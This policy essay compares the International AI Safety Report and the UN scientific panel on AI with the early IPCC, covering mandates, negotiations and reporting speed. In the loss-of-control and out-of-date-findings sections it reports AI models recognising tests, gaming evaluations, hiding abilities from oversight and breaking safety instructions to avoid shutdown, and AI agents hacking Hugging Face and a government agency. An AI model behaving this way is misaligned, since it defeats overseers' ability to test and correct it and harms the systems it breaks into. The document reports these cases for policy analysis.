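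By February 2026 the team had far more to report. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, although adoption probably remained below 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Twelve companies had published or updated plans, most of them voluntary, for managing the risks of more capable models.

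The report and its press release word one result differently. Bengio and colleagues write in the report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), refers instead to tasks that take "multiple hours". Both statements can be true, because agents sometimes succeed at long tasks on which they usually fail. But a minister who read only the release would have got a more dramatic impression than one who read the report.

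The 2026 edition also left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environmental effects of AI, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on what it calls emerging risks. To show the range of possible futures, it used scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters. That range had hardly changed since the 2025 edition. According to the 2026 edition, progress up to 2030 might still stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research.

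An unchanged range does not by itself show that an assessment has failed, since the estimate of warming from doubled carbon dioxide also hardly changed between 1979 and 1990. But that estimate was a pair of numbers that engineers could use, and a range of "slow, steady or very fast" is much less useful to a government making plans.

### Loss of control in the three texts

In these reports, loss of control means roughly that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This risk is among the most disputed in all three editions.

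The 2024 interim report recorded broad agreement that existing AI systems were too limited to pose a risk of loss of control. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but so serious that governments should still pay attention to it. The report did not choose between these views, and researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood.

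The 2025 report described a similar range of opinion but split the question into two parts. In the scenarios experts usually discuss, AI systems would need to be much more capable, and they would have to use their capabilities in ways that undermined human control. Researchers can look for evidence on each part separately. Since the interim report, they had seen modest progress in some of the relevant capabilities, such as programming, operating a computer without help and finding ways around oversight.

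The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 still judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but it included more observations of worrying behaviour than before. Models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. Bengio told the news site Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

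These observations also weaken the more reassuring part of the finding. Experts base their judgment that current systems are not capable enough partly on tests, and a model that recognises a test may not show everything it can do. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release.

In 21 months, the experts assembled a set of observations that both sides can accept, but they did not settle how likely loss of control is. A sceptic can point out that a model that games a test is still running on its developer's computers, under its developer's control. Someone more worried will see the same behaviour as an early version of what would make a stronger system dangerous. Deciding between them requires knowing whether such behaviour grows with capability and whether developers can train it away, and evidence on both is still coming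 in.

A judgement about existing systems also goes out of date when developers build new ones. In July 2026, speaking as co-chair of the UN panel, Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users. Later that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident was far smaller than the scenarios in the reports, but the UN panel connected it with loss of control in its September brief.

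### Criticisms, and a proposal for two reports

Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper in August 2024, after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford University's Martin School. Only the interim report had appeared by then. They called it the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and listed its limitations.

They thought the report's scope was narrow. It left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already had large effects on societies, and covered only risks, when many governments care at least as much about benefits. The Irish member of the advisory panel had similar misgivings and wrote in a brief dissent that the report's general tone was "excessively negative".

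The usual defence of a narrow report is that it is quicker to write and gives governments less to quarrel over. Bengio's team narrowed the scope further in 2026, partly to complement the UN panel, whose preliminary report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety. This division of labour is sensible as long as the UN panel treats those subjects in enough depth. Until it does, a government concerned mainly with privacy will find the 2026 edition less useful than the previous one.

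Another complaint was that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The 2026 list includes Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines, but its 29 countries are only about 15 per cent of the UN's members. A report may still influence governments that had no hand in it. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006, and that the UN drew on in its own work. The review is only a partial precedent for the AI report, because the IPCC had already published three full assessments by 2006 and Stern's readers had largely accepted the science before he added the economics. Readers of the AI report have no earlier account of that kind to start from.

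The interim report used only published sources that its writers considered to be of high quality. These included some work that had not been peer reviewed, because research on advanced AI moves so fast that much of the best work appears before review. The report had no means of including classified or company data. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect data from companies and remove sensitive details before passing it on. Some of the 2026 report's evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks came from the AI companies' own security analyses. This evidence is valuable, but outsiders cannot easily check what a company has chosen to leave out.

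The report's mandate was also short. The first mandate ran for a year, and each version of the report has come out shortly before a summit, first in Seoul, then in Paris, and then the India AI Impact Summit. As of early October 2026, the organisers do not appear to have announced a third edition, although they have published shorter Key Updates between editions. This arrangement allowed the team to change the scope within a year, which a body with a fixed mandate might have had to negotiate. However, the report depends on a government or a summit host wanting another edition.

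Pouget and colleagues proposed two separate reports to deal with these problems. The UN would produce a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits over several years, and governments would take part in the drafting much as they do in the IPCC. The process would be slow, but officials who had argued over the text would know the subject and might feel bound by the result. Independent scientists would write the other report, at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI alone. It would have a permanent host and long-term funding, and governments would have little say in it beyond, for example, endorsing the questions it should address. The UN could formally ask for the annual report as a contribution to its own, but each could be published without waiting for the other and could reach different conclusions.

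They considered three hosts for the annual report and found a drawback to each. The network of national AI safety institutes had technical staff and close ties to companies, but its members were few, mostly rich and friendly with one another. The OECD had long experience of producing yearly technical reports, but China was unlikely to join as an equal partner. The International Science Council, the successor to one of the advisory group's three sponsors, was the most independent and inclusive, but it depends on money raised project by project, a weakness similar to the one that had crippled the advisory group. They wanted Britain to keep the existing report going until one of the three took over.

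Britain has done so, and the annual report still has no permanent host. The UN did not follow the advice about governments. It created a second expert body, although Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy of involving member states. After one preliminary report, it is too early to say whether they were right.

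They had also suggested that the two efforts share some experts, and Bengio now has a leading role in both. This should help the teams avoid duplicating work, but it also means that agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

### Advisory group, early IPCC report or neither

The report has about as much authority as the advisory group had. Experts write it, it binds no state, and its sponsors could let it lapse. But the advisory group's members worked without money for three agency heads, while Bengio's team has a secretariat and presents its findings to ministers. The advisory group could also suggest policies, which Bengio's team may not do. Bengio is careful about this distinction. When he told Transformer that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, he was speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair.

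As a document, the 2026 edition is more like the long chapters of an early IPCC report, which scientists write. It is 220 pages long, reviews a large literature and goes through two rounds of comment, as the IPCC's second assessment did in 1995. Agrawala found that some 700 experts from 58 countries reviewed that assessment's chapters on impacts and responses in the first round, and that every member government could comment in the second round. IPCC officials outside the writing teams then checked how the writers had handled the comments. Bengio's writers decide for themselves how to handle comments, and their report has no equivalent of the short summary that governments approve at the end of the IPCC process.

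The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation is less famous, but a better match than either. It assesses what radiation does to people and the environment. Governments supply it with data, commission its reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the results. Only 31 countries have a place on the committee. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of the technology. The committee's advantages over Bengio's report are a permanent place in the UN and General Assembly resolutions that acknowledge its findings.

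## How the IPCC and the UN panel were set up, and what they may study

The WMO's executive council founded the IPCC in 1988 with a short resolution that set two tasks and left nearly all the procedure open. The UN General Assembly founded its AI panel in 2025 with four pages of terms that diplomats had negotiated for months. Governments asked the early IPCC to recommend policies, but they do not allow the AI panel to recommend policies or study military uses of AI.

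### The decisions of 1987 and 1988

Several governing bodies had considered climate change before the council acted. In WMO's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1988), the council cites a resolution on climate change by WMO's congress of member states, its own earlier discussion, a decision of UNEP's governing council and a General Assembly resolution of December 1987. It also mentions recent international meetings that had updated the assessment of climate change, presumably Villach and the workshops that followed.

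The council asked the IPCC to assess the scientific information on climate change, including what governments needed to judge its consequences, and to formulate "realistic response strategies". The council saw an urgent need to find out how far national and international action could delay climate change.

The resolution is most detailed about the delegates. Choosing them was the "sole prerogative of sovereign governments", but the council wanted people of the highest possible rank who knew about science, the environment and policy. It set no limit on the number of members, no term of office, no rule on conflicts of interest and no deadline for a report. According to Agrawala, the founders cared so much about the delegates because they believed that the effect of scientific opinion on climate policy would depend on who gave it and how they had reached it, as well as on what they said.

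Thirty-five governments sent representatives to the first session in Geneva that November, according to the journal notice *Conferences & Meetings*. They turned the council's two tasks into three by separating the science of climate change from its impacts, and gave each one to a working group. Representatives of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States chaired the groups.

Malta, meanwhile, had taken the subject to the UN General Assembly. Its draft resolution, *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (1988), used "common heritage", a phrase lawyers associated with shared ownership of the deep seabed. The final version, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), instead called climate change a "common concern of mankind". Malta had also warned of severe economic and social consequences, which other governments changed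 to "potentially severe". The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 6 December.

Despite the softer wording, governments wanted more from the IPCC than the WMO's council had asked for. They requested "a comprehensive review and recommendations" on the state of the science, the social and economic impacts, and ways to delay or limit climate change. They also wanted the review to cover existing treaties that might need strengthening and what a future climate convention might contain. Neither 1988 text contains the rule that IPCC reports may not prescribe policy, which came later.

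### Three working groups and the first report

The IPCC's bureau, a steering body of fifteen countries, met in February 1989 to approve the working groups' plans. The meeting record (IPCC, 1989) shows how quickly a fairly narrow subject began to broaden.

Fifty scientists from 20 countries had helped to plan the science report. They intended to summarise earlier assessments and newer research in about 200 pages, without running new climate models. The models disagreed about regional changes, so the group would examine why in four regions: monsoon South Asia, the Sahel, the Mediterranean and the Great Plains of North America. Delegates asked the group to add polar regions, southern oceans and more deserts. The bureau replied that many more regional studies would be impractical in 18 months, and recommended that the group explain its choice of regions.

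The group on impacts had chosen five areas, including agriculture and the oceans. Delegates wanted it to also consider tropical diseases, hydroelectric power, trade, nomadic peoples and migration, and to look at the benefits of warming as well as the harm. They also asked it to include economists, sociologists and anthropologists as members.

The group on responses planned to study how to limit climate change and adapt to it, and what laws, finance and technical help governments might need. Malta's delegate complained that the group had overlooked the Assembly's request about treaties, and offered his own outline for drawing up a climate convention. After considerable discussion, the bureau passed the matter to the group's steering committee.

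Each group was to write a 20-page summary of its results. Bolin, as chair, would combine the summaries into one document for the whole panel to approve by August 1990. The IPCC completed its first assessment report that month. Its main estimate of warming was already familiar, but governments now had it together with an assessment of the impacts and a set of possible responses.

Developing countries were poorly represented. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, told the bureau that the IPCC's success depended on the participation of scientists from as many countries as possible. The head of the WMO, G. O. P. Obasi, said developing countries understood how serious the problem was but lacked the money to take part fully. The IPCC set up a special committee to promote their involvement.

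### From an advisory report to resolution 79/325

In September 2024 an advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended an international scientific panel on AI in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Governments took up the idea the same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to the UN's broader Pact for the Future. They decided to create the panel and the Global Dialogue, and left the details for later.

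Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, records an outline in February 2025, a first full draft in March and four revisions between May and July. The table compares the last three revisions with the final text.

| | 4 June draft | 24 June draft | 17 July draft | Final text, 26 August |
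|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and term | 40 members, three years | Same | Same | Same |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Most members from one source | No limit | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Nominations to consider | From states and others | From states and others | Not mentioned | From states |
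| Updates to the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Agreement on AI governance | A chapter in a later UN review | A resolution | A declaration | "Common understandings" |

The panel's core task of reporting once a year did not change between June and August. Diplomats were mostly still arguing over who would sit on the panel and what governments would do after reading its work.

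In the 4 June draft, the UN General Assembly would only have encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. Diplomats later made disclosure a requirement, which strengthened the panel's independence, but they also dropped a phrase covering "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. This leaves candidates slightly more room to decide what counts as a conflict.

The limit on members from one country mattered because the United States and China have many of the leading AI researchers. The 24 June draft would have allowed each country up to two seats. The 17 July draft instead limited how many members could share an affiliation, so a country with strong researchers at many universities and companies could in principle have taken a large share of the panel. The UN General Assembly adopted both limits. It also restored the promise to give due consideration to governments' nominations,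 but not the matching promise about nominations from others. People whom governments had not nominated could still apply through an open call.

CADE describes the proposed resolution on AI governance as a contentious point in the negotiations. The proposal became a declaration in July, and the final text only requires the chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to hold consultations on common understandings. Governments could agree on a scientific panel more easily than on what should follow from its findings. In 1988, by contrast, they asked the IPCC to help prepare a possible treaty less than a month after its first session.

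The Assembly adopted the AI resolution by consensus on 26 August. According to the UN's press account of the meeting, Denmark, speaking for the EU, emphasised the panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, emphasised fair access to AI and help in building technical capacity. Its delegate warned that nobody should mistake the bloc's flexibility for a compromise on those priorities. The United States forced a vote on another resolution at the same meeting and cast the only vote against it, but let the AI resolution pass without a vote.

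### The two sets of terms compared

| | IPCC, as founded in 1988 | UN panel, as founded in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments, with no fixed number | 40 people serving in their personal capacity |
| Selection | Each government chooses its own representative | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the Assembly appoints the members |
| Qualifications | High rank, and knowledge of science and policy | Expertise in AI or a related field, with geographical and gender balance |
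| Subject | Climate change, its consequences and responses to it | The opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Policy recommendations | Requested by the General Assembly | Not allowed |
| Excluded subjects | None | Military AI |
| Reports | No schedule in the founding resolution | One a year, plus optional briefs |
| Duration | No end date | The Assembly may decide on the panel's future in its 2027–28 session |

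The AI panel's terms do more to protect its experts' independence, but the IPCC's terms gave its members more freedom in what they could study and propose. The IPCC could also expand when it took on a new topic, because governments could supply more authors. The AI panel has 40 members whatever the workload. They may form working groups but consult outside experts only "informally".

The AI panel is also less secure than the IPCC. The 1988 resolutions on the IPCC contain no expiry date, but the General Assembly may reconsider the AI panel's terms from September 2027, before the first members finish their three years in early 2029.

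The Secretary-General had to publish criteria for the panel's 40 seats and invite applications from anyone. More than 2,600 people were candidates. He recommended exactly 40, so the Assembly could do little except accept or reject them, and it appointed them all after a recorded vote in February 2026.

The members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, the most the resolution allows, and eight members are from African countries. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending press freedom. She is well placed to judge some of the evidence because the panel's subject includes AI's effects on public debate. Someone with her background would not have been an obvious choice to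 lead the IPCC's group on physical science.

### How civilian AI became a limit

The exclusion of military AI began in the preamble of the 4 June draft, where the diplomats described the Global Digital Compact as an agreement on action "in the non-military domain". They did not apply that restriction to the panel, so a member who wanted to assess AI in weapons could have argued that nothing in the draft prevented it.

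By 24 June the text said that the resolution itself "focuses on" civilian AI and does not touch the development or use of AI for military purposes. Under that wording, an assessor might have examined a civilian model that soldiers also use, provided that most of the work was about civilian uses. The UN General Assembly's draft of 17 July ruled out that reading by adding the "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to what the preamble limits to the non-military domain. The final text has the same wording.

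In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) treats the sentence in the preamble as an explicit limit on its work. It therefore leaves out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. It also leaves out malicious uses of chemistry and biology where they concern the military domain. The panel could perhaps have argued that the limit was weaker than it looks, because preambles usually give the background to a resolution and the numbered paragraphs give the instructions.

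The limit is awkward in the biological example. The panel may study whether an AI system would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but apparently not whether the same system would help a government's weapons programme, although much of the technical evidence would be the same. The panel also warns that competition between countries could lead them to neglect safety. Much of that competition is presumably military, and the panel cannot examine that part.

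There are still reasons to accept the exclusion of military AI. Governments keep most of the relevant evidence secret, so a panel that relies on published research would have had little to assess. Diplomats already discuss autonomous weapons in a separate UN forum in Geneva. A mandate that included military AI might also have failed to win consensus. These arguments apply better to weapons than to general-purpose models, which armies, companies and criminals can all use. Climate scientists did not face a similar problem in 1988, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

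### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and wrote its preliminary report in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The members took responsibility for the content and described it as a broad consensus, though no member had to endorse every point. In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised its first comprehensive report for 2027.

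The report covers AI science, uses in society, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, and governance. On its website, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Much of the evidence concerns testing. The panel points out that models can recognise tests, as Bengio's other report also described, that developers choose most of the test data governments see, and that standard tests become too easy for new models.

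The panel's security example is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. Its engineers fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced AI models. This is good evidence of what AI can do for defenders, but it is also concerning because an attacker could use the same models to look for the same flaws.

The panel's fullest discussion of loss of control is a single paragraph. In it, the members write that the risk grows significantly as developers give AI systems more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities. They do not say whether current systems could cause a loss of control, which Bengio's other team had answered in February.

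Some of the best evidence on benefits comes from education. In a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than those without one, and those whose AI tutor gave guided hints did 127 per cent better. When researchers later tested the students without help, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected from their practice. The guided tutor reduced this problem. A single experiment in one subject cannot settle how schools should use AI, but it shows that a tool's design can matter as much as access to it.

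The panel's comparison of countries' labour markets is less convincing, because the studies it relies on cover different groups of workers. It reports a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among young American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Danish data. The panel takes the difference as evidence that the same technology produces different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure is for workers aged 22 to 25 and the Danish result is not limited to that age group, so the findings could differ even if the two countries' institutions were identical.

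The chapters on rights and culture cover problems that a report on catastrophic risk might leave out. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. The panel concludes that AI is not ready for high-stakes use in such languages unless developers have adapted and tested it for them.

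Three months was a short time for all this, and parts of the report look rushed. According to the executive summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the economic chapter gives roughly 60 per cent since 1940, for the United States only. The discrepancy is small, but a delegate who wanted to discredit the report could use it.

The panel also came close to recommending policies. It wrote that the arrival of AI agents "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It called a UN-based platform a promising option for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Its statement that banning all access to generative AI for children would conflict with useful applications in education and health care is closer to a description of consequences. Describing consequences is hard to separate from recommending policies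 when a panel has to write about governance as well as technology. The first IPCC members had less need to separate the two, because the Assembly had asked them for recommendations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is candid about what it does not know. It lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether faster work on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive
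- how AI will affect jobs, particularly for people starting their careers
- how much AI helps non-state groups to misuse chemistry and biology
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its full life cycle
- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to the disposal of old hardware
- whether existing laws, standards and company policies work
- how the effects of AI on individuals add up to effects on society

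These gaps cover most of the panel's subject, and the one on jobs is in some tension with its confident reading of the American and Danish data.

The panel's first brief, in September 2026, was about the Hugging Face break-in. The resolution lets the panel choose the subjects of its briefs, so it could respond to the event within about two months without asking governments for a new mandate. The members planned further briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety, governance, space and financial markets.

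### One physical question or seven domains

The IPCC's subject was always broader than people sometimes suggest. By February 1989 its delegates were discussing tropical diseases and migration, and its responses group was planning work on finance and law. But a chain of cause and effect connected these subjects. The responses group would prepare scenarios of future emissions, the science group would estimate how those emissions would change the climate, and the impacts group would study how those changes would affect crops or coasts. Experts on malaria and sea level could therefore start from the same estimate of warming.

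The seven AI domains involve the same technology but have no such quantity in common. A better estimate of how fast AI agents are improving would help researchers assess cyberattacks, and perhaps effects on jobs. It would be much less useful for studying deepfakes of schoolchildren, which criminals can already make. The panel's evidence from schools and clinics suggests that results often depend on teachers, local languages and follow-up care as well as on how capable the AI is.

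The panel's broad mandate therefore means it covers each subject in less depth. If each member worked on only one domain, there would be fewer than six people for each, and the report gives each domain between two and four pages. The IPCC planned 200 pages for the physical science alone. Breadth also makes balance harder to define. The panel promised an analysis without undue optimism or pessimism, but there is no common unit for weighing better eye screening in India against a small chance of losing control of AI. The number of pages each subject gets partly reflects a judgement about its importance, and readers who disagree can fairly call it arbitrary.

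Governments can also choose more freely which findings to notice. A finance ministry can quote the chapter on productivity and ignore the one on security. Readers of IPCC reports can be selective too, but they cannot as easily accept the estimates of crop losses while rejecting the warming that causes them.

However, the political case for a broad scope is strong, since most countries do not build leading AI models. The Group of 77's statement suggests that a panel limited to extreme risks would have had trouble winning consensus in the Assembly.

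A broad mandate also has a scientific justification, because some risks span more than one domain. The panel reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. Experts who studied only dangerous capabilities might test a model in English and find its safeguards adequate, while experts who studied only access might welcome the same model's arrival in East Africa. Both groups could miss that the safeguards may be weaker in local languages. It is also less clear for AI than it was for climate which danger will matter most, so a narrow mandate could have excluded it.

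The broad mandate is probably worth keeping, but the panel needs something to connect its chapters. It could borrow the three paths for AI progress in Bengio's other report and ask what each would mean for jobs, schools, security and rights. The chapters would then start from the same assumptions, as the IPCC's could, though governments would still not get a single number. Members would have to do this soon, because they are due to present one comprehensive report, in May 2027, before the session in which the Assembly may decide whether the panel continues.

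## How fast each assessment moved, and how fast its subject did

The UN panel on AI works to a much tighter schedule than the IPCC does today, although the IPCC was also quick at first. A worldwide panel began reporting somewhat sooner after an alarm about AI than after one about climate, and AI assessors publish far more often than climate assessors, but they have a much harder time keeping up with changes in their subject.

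### From alarm to first report

The IPCC held its first session about 37 months after the Villach conference and completed its first report about 58 months after it. Bengio's first full AI report came about 15 months after Bletchley, the UN resolution after 22 months and the UN panel's preliminary report after 32. Measured only by the time to a first report, AI assessment moved almost four times as fast.

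That comparison is unfair to the climate scientists. Bengio's International AI Safety Report summarised the research for governments, as Bolin's SCOPE review had done, and the SCOPE review was ready before the Villach meeting. Climate science was faster if these two documents are compared. The IPCC and the UN scientific panel on AI are a better match, but which was faster still depends on the start and end points chosen.

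| Interval | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening meeting to the panel's first session | 37 months | 28 months |
| Opening meeting to the panel's first report of any kind | 58 months | 32 months |
| Opening meeting to the panel's first comprehensive report | 58 months | 42 months, if it is on time |
| Experts' public call to the panel's first comprehensive report | 58 months | 48 months, if it is on time |

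The preliminary report took three months to write, so it is a poor match for the IPCC's first assessment, which three working groups prepared. If the AI sequence instead ends with the UN panel's first comprehensive report, due in May 2027, it is 16 months shorter than the climate one. The last row also moves the start to the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which is arguably a closer equivalent of Villach, a meeting of experts, than Bletchley, a meeting of governments. The AI sequence is then ten months shorter, a difference that a delay to one report could eliminate.

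Governments also took about as long to act on AI as on climate. WMO's council asked for an intergovernmental assessment 20 months after Villach, and the General Assembly created the AI panel 22 months after Bletchley, though governments had accepted the idea a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact. The IPCC finished its first assessment 21 months after it began meeting, and its reputation for slowness comes from its later work. The UN panel will have had about 14 months if it delivers in May 2027.

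### Time between reports

Each of the IPCC's five-to-seven-year cycles now produces at least three main reports and a synthesis, according to Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*. In the sixth cycle, two of the main reports were more than 2,000 pages long and the other was more than 3,000.

Even at that length, the IPCC's reports cover a shrinking share of the research. Al Khourdajie cites a calculation by Ford and colleagues that compares the number of studies cited by the IPCC with the number of climate studies in Web of Science, a large index of academic papers. The ratio was 60 per cent for the first assessment and around 15 per cent for the sixth. So if the sixth assessment cited, for example, ten times as many studies as the first, there were about forty times as many to choose from.

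Al Khourdajie points out that the authors may have become more selective, and a lower ratio does no harm if the papers they leave out add little. But with so many papers, authors are more likely to overlook an important one. He thinks software could help them find relevant studies and keep a running map of the research, but not judge a study's quality or weigh conflicting results. The volume of reading is unlikely to explain the whole length of the cycle, because governments also argue over the timetable.

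Bengio's team published its first full edition eight months after its interim report, and the second about a year later. The UN panel plans to publish its next report ten months after its preliminary one. Researchers convened by Stanford University have been assessing AI on roughly the IPCC's schedule. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes their third five-yearly report, which came out in November 2026 under Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor. The report covers events as recent as the Hugging Face break-in. But the previous one dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT, so anyone who relied on the series alone had to wait until 2026 to read how chatbots were affecting schools, jobs and elections.

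### Speed compared with the subject

Carbon dioxide measured at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii averaged about 346 parts per million in 1985 and about 354 in 1990, a rise of just over 2 per cent. For AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR works out how long human experts need for a set of software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time.

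The panel writes that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can do has been doubling every four to seven months. Over the 32 months from Bletchley to the preliminary report, that makes between 4.6 and 8 doublings, or a 24-fold to 256-fold increase. The panel's chart gives more precise rates of one doubling every 6.6 months until October 2024 and one every 4.6 months since. At those rates, the length would have doubled about six times between Bletchley and the report, an increase of around 75-fold.

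Climate scientists also measure carbon dioxide increases in doublings, because each doubling warms the earth by about the same amount. Carbon dioxide rose by about one-thirtieth of a doubling between 1985 and 1990.

Neither number measures danger. If a full doubling of carbon dioxide brings 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, even a thirtieth of a doubling will eventually add between 0.05 and 0.15°C. Other greenhouse gases add more warming, and much of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries. The 75-fold increase in task length applies mostly to software, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems still struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. The harm a model does also depends on who can use it and what safeguards it has.

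A more important difference is that climate scientists could use the rise in carbon dioxide they measured to estimate the warming it would cause. Their estimate for a doubling of carbon dioxide was uncertain by a factor of three, but it gave ministers a rough idea of what to expect. Nobody can say how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles, so assessors can report that trend precisely and still leave governments unsure how worried to be.

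AI researchers also have to keep replacing their tests as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the best models answered 36 per cent correctly in 2023 and now answer about 95 per cent, so the test can barely measure further improvement. Climate scientists, by contrast, have measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa since 1958, so readers can compare its level from one IPCC report to the next.

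### How quickly findings went out of date

Bengio's team counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems in February 2026, and by July the UN panel put the weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. Some of the difference may not be growth, since the two groups may have counted different products and the February figure was a minimum. Still, that figure was low by July. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, a Kenyan newspaper story about the report's release at a university there in September, repeats the 700 million without an update.

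The same report put the programming tasks that AI agents could do reliably at about half an hour of a person's work, and that figure probably went out of date faster. If that length also doubles every four to seven months, it will be between 100 minutes and four hours by February 2027, when a minister might still be using the 2026 edition.

Findings about jobs have held up better. The UN panel's figure of a roughly 15 per cent relative fall in employment among young Americans in exposed jobs came from a 2025 study by Stanford researchers. Infobae reports their later estimate, for June 2026, as 19 per cent, so the panel's figure was already out of date when it was published. But both estimates show a fall, and the older one was still close enough for a finance minister to use.

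The finding that went out of date most seriously was about AI systems that break rules. In the summary of its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that systems had violated their safety instructions "in laboratory settings" to avoid being shut down. Less than twelve weeks later, when the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, Bengio said that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

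The July wording may have been out of date before the panel published it on 1 July, because dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* dates the hack to between May and July. Still, the wording was not wrong, and the panel had also warned, without mentioning laboratories, that agents were already violating instructions.

### The evidence dilemma and the shorter formats

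Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks appears. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Governments faced a version of this dilemma over climate. The IPCC initially expected that it would take a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally, and that emissions in the meantime would commit the earth to further warming. But climate scientists could use physics to calculate the warming in advance, and were mainly waiting for observations to confirm it. AI researchers usually can't find out what a system does until a company has built it.

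Testing and publishing then take more time. The UN panel cites tests in which AI agents outperformed human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but had less success with eight-hour tasks. It adds that capabilities have improved since, so readers should treat the results as a minimum. Reporting a minimum is sensible when a subject moves fast, because it stays true as the technology improves, although it becomes steadily less informative.

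Outsiders may also learn of an event only months later. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* recounts that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced at the UN in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked into one of his government's agencies in June. The evidence existed when the panel published its July report, but the panel had no public account of it to assess.

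Both groups of AI assessors have introduced shorter publications to save time. Bengio's team issued two Key Updates between its 2025 and 2026 editions. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and what they meant for the risks, and the November update covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. The updates cut the longest wait for new findings from a year to about nine months. The UN panel's thematic briefs can be faster still. The panel released the first as an "advance unedited version" about two months after the break-in became public.

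The IPCC's equivalent is the special report, which covers one subject between the main assessments. At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, governments asked for a special report on 1.5°C of warming, and the IPCC approved it 34 months later, in October 2018. That is slightly longer than the whole AI sequence from Bletchley to the preliminary report. The special report was far more thorough than a UN brief, and governments approved its summary line by line. Its pace also suited its subject, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by only about 2 per cent in that time.

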